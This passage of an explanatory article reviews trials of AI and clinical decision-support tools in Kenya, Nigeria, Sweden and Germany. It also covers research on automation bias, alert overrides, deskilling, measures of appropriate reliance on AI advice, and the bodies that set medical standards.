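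The researchers repeated the ratings with two OpenAI models in place of the physicians and found larger falls in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. They suggest this may be because a language model had already been checking the officers' notes during the visits. Officers who had learned to meet one model's criteria would probably score well with another.

Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered said they felt no better. Many coughs and fevers seen in a clinic clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

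### A randomised trial of the same tool

Four days after the first study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

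Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the difference favoured the tool but was not significant.

The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel would rate a diagnosis or treatment plan favourably were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the model's wording and not a change in what the officer did. The researchers found no clear gain when they looked at particular treatments. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the groups did not differ significantly in their use of malaria drugs or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, and the one for fever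 covered only 315 patients.

Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and officers who had the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. That saving may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the system. Hospital admissions and deaths were rare in both groups (14 patients with the tool and 17 without), and reviewers attributed none of them to the software.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

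With the tool, treatment failed for 102 patients and did not fail for 4,591, so the odds of failure were 102 to 4,591. Without it, they were 94 to 4,560. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse for the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means 23% lower odds of failure with the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a likely cause is how patients were spread across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, and with 103 officers in 16 clinics, those with and without the tool can easily end up unevenly spread. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 and 585 did. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman whoever provided it, perhaps because sicker people went there, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

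An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Patients did better with the tool at each clinic (odds ratios of 0.74 at clinic A and 0.77 at clinic B) but worse when the clinics were combined (1.18), because most of the tool's patients went to clinic A, where outcomes were worse. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, so its odds ratio is closer to those for the individual clinics. Adjusting for individual officers also matters, because a busy officer with an unusual failure rate can distort the raw totals.

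The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one, though it relies on a statistical model of how clinics and officers differ. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the method draws each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### What a rare outcome can rule out

The 95% interval around the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Per 1,000 patients, the range is from 13 fewer failures to one more, with a central estimate of five fewer. The trial does not establish that the tool helped, but it makes a large benefit or a large increase in failures unlikely.

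The range is wide because precision depends mainly on the number of failures, and there were only 196 among more than 9,000 patients. The failure rate without the tool was 2%, as Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they write that failures were less common than they had anticipated. They were optimistic about the size of the effect, since they enrolled enough patients to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%.

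A tool as good as the first study suggested would not have come close to that. If AI Consult prevents 13% of treatment errors, and half of all treatment failures result from such errors, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, the rate would fall only to about 1.7%. The reduction could be larger if the tool were especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors, but on these assumptions the trial would probably have missed a real benefit, so its result is compatible with the earlier finding of fewer errors. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

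Two weeks is also too short to reveal some errors. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which she took for a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might have recovered from the cold within 14 days and counted as a success.

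### Physicians who saw the same patients

Abaluck and colleagues had physicians examine patients in person rather than relying on written notes alone. Their test involved 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker first saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, usually by the next day. The researchers used these ratings only for the later patients, about 450 of them, because a software error had always put the original plan first for the earlier ones.

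After reading the comments, the health workers revised the diagnosis for 41% of patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The on-site physicians saw little difference. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often (36% of patients versus 38%) but included more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful (10 per 100 patients versus 8). In 51% of cases, the physicians judged the two plans equally harmful.

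The researchers also asked academic physicians at a university and its teaching hospital to review the written plans for 59 of the patients. They had chosen these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the results do not represent patients in general. They do allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of reviewer:

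| Change from original to revised plan, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −16 | −4 |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −13 | −5 |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8 | −7 |
| Plans judged less harmful than the other version | +25 | −7 |

All of the academic physicians' estimated changes in this table were statistically significant, and none of the on-site physicians' were. The academics supplied twice as many ratings, so their estimates are more precise. The two groups' estimates were almost the same for long-term harm and differed most on which plan they preferred.

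Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The model often recommended more care for it, and the academic physicians expected a larger benefit from that care than the on-site physicians did. The researchers had described high blood pressure in their instructions to the model as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in a published sample response, the model advised a health worker to recheck a reading of 163/107 immediately and start or adjust treatment if it stayed high. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood the future risks better because of their longer training. Alternatively, the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment, or had come about something more urgent. The reviewers disagreed partly about the purpose of the visit, and more accurate measurement would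 not resolve that disagreement.

For three conditions, the researchers did not have to rely on opinion. They offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered a test during the visit. The results were mixed:

- **Malaria:** The revised plans contained about 30 fewer tests, and only one of the tests they dropped was positive. In that case, the model had advised the health worker to confirm malaria with a test before treating it. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.
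- **Urinary tract infection:** The revised plans added 15 tests, of which one was positive.
- **Anaemia:** The revised plans added 27 tests, of which one was positive. At under 4%, that is a lower rate than the 11% the researchers found by screening broadly.

Across the three conditions, the share of cases with the wrong treatment barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The on-site physicians, whose judgement was the other reference standard, had ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients whose laboratory blood tests indicated anaemia. A health worker who correctly suspected anaemia could therefore have been marked wrong for disagreeing with a physician who had missed it.

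### Breast cancer screening

Doctors have a narrower question to answer in breast cancer screening than in a clinic visit, and they can check most of their answers. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

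Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This result does not depend on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms, because radiologists using the software found a larger share of cancers without wrongly recalling more healthy women. They also had fewer readings to do.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The top of the interval was an 18% increase, so they called the software non-inferior. The trial did not show that the software reduced interval cancers, although it enrolled more than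 ten times as many people as the trial in Kenya.

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for the same reason. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with the software and 52,872 without it. Combined with the published rates, these imply about 82 interval cancers and roughly 340 cancers found at screening with the software, compared with about 93 and 260 without it. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from finding about 80 more cancers at screening, rather than from the drop of about 11 in interval cancers.

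Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. The extra cancers detected with the software were probably ones that would otherwise have surfaced later, at another screening or through symptoms, or would never have caused any trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. Encouragingly, the gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers, and fewer of the interval cancers in the software group were invasive (75 against 89). Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women will die.

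### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

Some decision support saves time without reducing errors. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) covers a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and his colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three written cases of rare diseases, taken from published reports. One described a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, who had ringing in his ears, hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes. Half the physicians could use Prof. Valmed, and the others used conventional search tools.

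Physicians with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206. Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. Before they consulted their sources, the figures were 22.2% and 23.3%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Prof. Valmed alone was also correct in 33.3% of cases, so physicians who simply adopted its answer could not have done better than that on average.

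Reaching the same accuracy in half the time would help a busy hospital. But only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology, and three rare diseases are too few to show how the software performs on ordinary patients. The physicians who used it rated their confidence in their diagnoses at 57% on average, far above their accuracy.

An earlier trial from an overlapping team had the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than students with conventional resources but took longer (505 seconds per case against 287). The students also did better than the model alone, which suggests that they used the extra time to question its answers. The trials differed in both users and software, so it is hard to say which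 explains the contrast.

### Why better plans may not lead to better results

In both Kenya and Nigeria, improvements were clearest when reviewers read the notes, and smaller or absent when researchers used laboratory tests, patients' later health or the opinion of a physician who had examined the patient. We would expect this pattern if the tools improved the written record more than the care.

Patients' reports also have faults. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic and looked for it elsewhere after the officer rightly refused. Counting those visits as failures would make a tool look worse for preventing unnecessary prescriptions.

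Missing information explains part of the result in Kano. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' descriptions of their patients with the physicians', kept the original care plans, and asked the model for new comments. Its advice about laboratory tests came closer to what the physicians had done, but its advice about prescriptions hardly changed. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Better notes would have helped only a little, unless the physicians had also left out something important.

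Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

The earlier study suggests that persuasion can lead officers to resolve more alerts. During the first month, officers with the tool left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they ranked against others. The rate among officers with the tool fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda had also made the software faster around the same time,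 so persuasion may not explain all of the improvement. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives because they wanted to test the tool in ordinary use, which may have made its effect smaller.

The trial's comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The two studies ran back to back in the same network, each with just over 100 clinicians, so many officers probably took part in both. If so, some of those who worked without AI Consult in the trial had used it a few weeks earlier and would have kept whatever they had learned. Officers in the two groups also shared clinics and could discuss cases. Either prior use or these discussions would narrow the gap between the groups.

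Following more advice helps only if the advice is good or the clinician can tell when it is not. In Kano, the model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 2 would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 1.3 would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions and check which ones the health workers had adopted. The health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that moved towards the physician's plan and 34% of those that moved away from it, so they could barely tell the two apart. If they had followed every suggestion, they would have made two unhelpful changes for every three helpful ones.

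The advice in Nairobi looks much better, with 92% approval from the panel. But the panel, like the academic reviewers in Kano, judged it from the written record, and no physician examined the same patients to check. Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o. Far more capable models now exist and would probably give better advice, but that advice would still depend on what the officer had noticed and typed.

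## What errors do people make with automated advice?

Good advice reduces errors only if people can tell when to follow it, which the health workers in Kano could barely do. One cause of errors is automation bias, the tendency to check too little and so follow automated advice when it is wrong or miss problems it doesn't flag. People also dismiss correct advice. If they rely on software for long enough, they may lose the skill they need to check it.

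### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers from healthcare and other fields. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard pooled the four healthcare studies with the most similar methods. In three of them, clinicians read heart tracings with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders. When the computer's output was wrong, people who saw it were 26% more likely to make the wrong decision than people who did not (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

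With the faulty output, 54% of decisions were wrong, compared with 42% without it. So most people who agreed with the computer's mistake would probably have made the same mistake alone, perhaps because tracings that a computer misreads are often hard for doctors to read too.

Researchers can isolate the errors that advice causes by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. In four such studies, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Overall accuracy could still improve. In one study, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. Some patients would have received a wrong answer only because their clinician had consulted the system.

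Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than real products are, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how often wrong advice misleads them at work. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation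 bias may be a general tendency to defer to advice when unsure.

### Missing what the software did not flag

People can also take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe a list of drugs in each of nine scenarios. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for the patient. In three scenarios there were no alerts, in three the software flagged the dangerous drug, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check each alert against a drug reference built into the program.

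| | Students who missed the dangerous drug | Students who left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how often the software could fail before it did more harm than good. If it failed to flag a share *f* of dangerous drugs, students would miss 8(1 − *f*) + 78*f* percent of them, which is below the 49% they missed without alerts as long as *f* is less than about 59%. Even a mediocre checker would therefore have reduced the total missed, but a patient whose dangerous drug it failed to flag would have been safer without it. The estimate ignores the harm from false alerts and assumes that students would trust the software equally, whatever its accuracy. The students were also inexperienced, and no real patient was at risk.

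Interrupting the students or giving them longer lists made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

Specialists can make the same error. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without software. For cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, which included the usual mix of women who attend screening, radiologists found more cancers with software than without it, so any losses of this kind were smaller than the gains.

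### Dismissing alerts

Doctors who see many pointless alerts get used to clicking past them. Overriding an alert is an error only if the alert deserved attention, which researchers have to establish from the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where software produced 24,849 drug interaction warnings over three years and clinicians overrode about 60% of them. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% of these 496 decisions appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

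Results were much worse for alerts about drugs and kidney function. Physicians overrode 78% of these, according to *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, and reviewers considered only 29% of 289 overrides appropriate. In most of the justified cases, the patient's kidney function had only dipped temporarily. The two kinds of alert differed modestly in how often they were overridden, at 60% and 78%, but far more in the share of overrides that were mistakes, at 32% and 71%. A hospital that looked only at its override rates would miss this larger difference.

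When alerts are often irrelevant, dismissing them becomes a sensible habit. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93% of the time but missed the 28 relevant ones. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected the alerts to be poor, so the 7.3% figure does not describe alerts in general.

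Whoever decides when an alert appears shares responsibility when clinicians override it. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a hospital's older system with the commercial one that replaced it. The commercial system had much higher rates of alerts and overrides. They found no harm among 43 overridden warnings about drugs that patients should not take together, but 43 cases are too few to rule out rare injuries.

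### Losing skill through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating part of a job can make the rest harder. She was writing about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the others, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. But people lose manual skills they rarely use, are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need, and are bad at watching a display where almost nothing happens. When the plant behaves abnormally and the operator has to take control, the work demands more skill than usual, yet the operator has had less practice than operators had before automation.

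Bainbridge added that the first generation of operators had learned by running plants by hand, so a plant might work well for years on skills that their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to practise.

In a 2025 Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Four centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn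 into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for differences between the patients. But the researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and other things may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that fall could be due to chance.

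*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software, 31.5% while they used it, and 30.0% after it was removed. Only the less experienced doctors did significantly better with the software, and their improvement did not clearly persist without it.

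Both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, and they may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any such habit could have faded. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out some loss. Its experienced doctors found growths in 28.3% of examinations before the software and 27.2% after, and the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Neither study tests Bainbridge's longer-term worry about people who never learn to work unaided. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

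### Two scores for reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it should be followed and rejecting it when it should be rejected. To measure it, researchers often ask people to answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out two common scores for such experiments:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right

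relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

Cases in which the person and the software agreed from the start do not count, because they cannot show whether the person relied on the advice. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about whether 140 patients are ill:

| | Doctor switches | Doctor keeps the first answer | Total |
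|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, advice right | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doctor right, advice wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Relative AI reliance is 60/100, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 28/40, or 0.7. Perfect reliance would give 1 on both. Researchers need both scores because a doctor who always followed the program would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

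Even together, the scores can mislead because they don't show how often each situation occurs. This doctor is right about 60 + 28 = 88 patients, but would have been right about 100 by following the program every time.

### What the person could have known

Both scores measure reliance by which answer proved correct, so they have the same weakness as outcome bias. If a program is right in 90% of similar cases and nothing about the current patient looks unusual, following it is sensible. Yet that decision counts as a failure under both scores whenever the patient is among the other 10%.

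Ziyang Guo and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often each sign accompanies a correct answer. They define reliance as how often a person follows the advice, and separately measure how well the person chooses when to follow it.

Say the program in the example also displays its confidence:

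| Program's confidence | Program right | Doctor right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Low | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If the doctor has no other clue, the best policy is to follow high-confidence advice and reject the rest. This gives the right answer for 80 + 30 = 110 patients. The policy's reliance scores would be 0.8 and 0.75, so even the best use of the available information scores below 1.

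The real doctor was right for 88 patients, 22 fewer than the ideal, partly because the doctor followed the program only 72 times instead of 90. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 72 times would do so only when its confidence was high. They would be right for 64 of those 72 patients, 2 of the 18 other high-confidence patients and 30 of the low-confidence ones, or 96 in total. The doctor therefore lost 110 − 96 = 14 right answers by following the advice too rarely, and another 96 − 88 = 8 by following it in the wrong cases. The doctor could reduce the first loss by learning how good the program is, and the second by paying more attention to its confidence.

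The method requires researchers to know what information people had and how reliable it was. They can arrange this in an experiment, but it is much harder in a clinic, where doctors also use information that nobody records. But Hullman and colleagues argue that many studies gave participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to find the right answer (cited in Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*). Errors in those studies are poor evidence that people are biased.

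### Do people and software do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

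The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

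Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They also found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options, but not when it was to write or design something.

The experiments behind this average had very different results, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. The baseline is also demanding, because researchers learn only afterwards whether the person or the system was better, while an organisation has to choose in advance. Where the law or safety requires a person to make the final decision, a comparison with people alone is more useful.

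In October 2026, the same team published an update that covers generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

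In one trial that Sánchez describes, fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much better models now exist, so the software will more often outperform the people using it. In such cases, people's involvement has tended to lower performance.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Training and warnings have a mixed record. Goddard found some evidence that training helps people recognise a system's errors, but also a study in which it made no difference. Lyell's students followed wrong alerts even though the researchers had told them to check. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot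 show whether the course helped. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes flight-simulator research in which people did better after researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

Holding people accountable reduced automation bias in two of the studies that Goddard reviewed. In a third, telling people they were accountable had no effect, but those who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told so, made fewer errors. Changes to the display have also helped in single studies. People relied on a system more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. Showing people the state of the equipment seemed safer than telling them what to do.

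Explaining the software's reasoning is a popular remedy, but its results are inconsistent. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro's first analysis, although in the second they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Berger and colleagues re-examined the first set of studies and found that explanations were associated with better results when participants also learned the correct answer after each case (*g* = 0.30, compared with −0.31 for explanations without feedback). People may need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. However, only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study had randomly assigned feedback. Feedback is also hard to provide in medicine, where the right answer may take years to emerge or may never emerge.

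*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found similarly mixed results in 22 experiments, most of them with novices. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

Doctors do not always use advice that appears where they already work. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* analysed 162 randomised trials and found that systems that displayed advice within electronic charts or ordering screens were less likely to improve care than other systems (odds ratio 0.37). Doctors see most of their alerts on those screens, so they may have learned to ignore what appears there.

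Another approach is to have software handle some parts of a task and people handle others. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro's first analysis did this, too few for a clear result. In the second analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than either people or software achieved alone, whichever was better, though the studies may have differed in other ways. The Swedish screening programme took a version of this approach when it used software to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram.

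## Who has the authority to say which decisions are appropriate?

When a doctor dismisses an alert, the hospital, the patient's insurer and the doctor's own profession may disagree about whether that was an error. Usually one of them can enforce its answer. An insurer can refuse to pay for a scan, a regulator can ground an aircraft, and a court can order a hospital to compensate a patient. But the power to enforce a standard doesn't guarantee good reasons for it, because whoever sets the standard may know less than others do and may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong.

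### The parties that set standards

| Party | Source of its authority | What it knows | Its interest | How others can challenge its standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies | Members' expertise, and the laws and insurers that adopt their guidelines | Research evidence and everyday practice | Members' income and standing | Publish contrary evidence, or convene a different panel |
| Payers, such as insurers | The law or contract that lets them decide what to pay for | Bills and patterns of care across many patients | Spending less | Resubmit the request, appeal or sue |
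| Regulators | Powers that a legislature gave them | Test results and incident reports, many of them from manufacturers | Avoiding blame, both for disasters and for delays | Comment on draft rules, sue or lobby the legislature |
| Legislatures | Elections | What officials, lobbyists and voters tell them | Re-election | Vote, campaign or bring a constitutional case |
| Manufacturers | Control over a product's design and default settings | How the product works and how it fails in tests | Sales, and limiting their liability | Complain to the regulator, sue or buy another product |
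| Courts | The constitution and the law | One dispute in detail, through witnesses | Little financial stake | Appeal, or persuade the legislature to change the law |

These parties often depend on one another. An insurer that adopts a medical society's guideline can stop payment to a doctor who ignores it, which the society can't do itself. A regulator that approves an aircraft relies on the manufacturer's tests. Manufacturers seldom describe themselves as setting standards, but they choose an alert's default threshold, and a hospital that keeps the default accepts their judgement, perhaps without noticing.

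Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong, and they can reject the standard of a whole industry. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is therefore evidence of what is appropriate, but not conclusive evidence. Judges and juries also know how the decision turned out, which exposes them to outcome bias in malpractice suits and other cases.

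### Criteria written by doctors' organisations

In 2014 Congress tried to give professional standards some legal force while leaving each decision to the doctor. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act (*113th Congress Public Law 93*) required the health secretary to choose "appropriate use criteria" for advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. The secretary could choose only criteria that national specialty societies or other provider-led organisations had developed or endorsed, so an insurer's own criteria would not qualify without such an endorsement. The secretary also had to consider whether the criteria had broad support and whether others could review the studies behind them.

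The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had to put this into practice. Under the plan described in CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a doctor ordering a scan would consult approved software, which would report that the order met the criteria, that it did not, or that no criteria applied. The American College of Radiology's *Clinical Decision Support* explains that the law required doctors to consult the criteria but not to follow them. Medicare would pay for the scan only if the bill included proof of the consultation. CMS would eventually identify the doctors whose orders departed most from the criteria and make them obtain prior authorization, the payer's approval before treatment.

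This plan penalised a pattern of departures from the criteria, but not single ones. That suits criteria based on panel ratings, which Shekelle and colleagues had found were better for comparing populations than for directing one patient's care. A doctor with unusual patients could still have looked like an outlier, and CMS never published a method for distinguishing such doctors from those who made inappropriate decisions.

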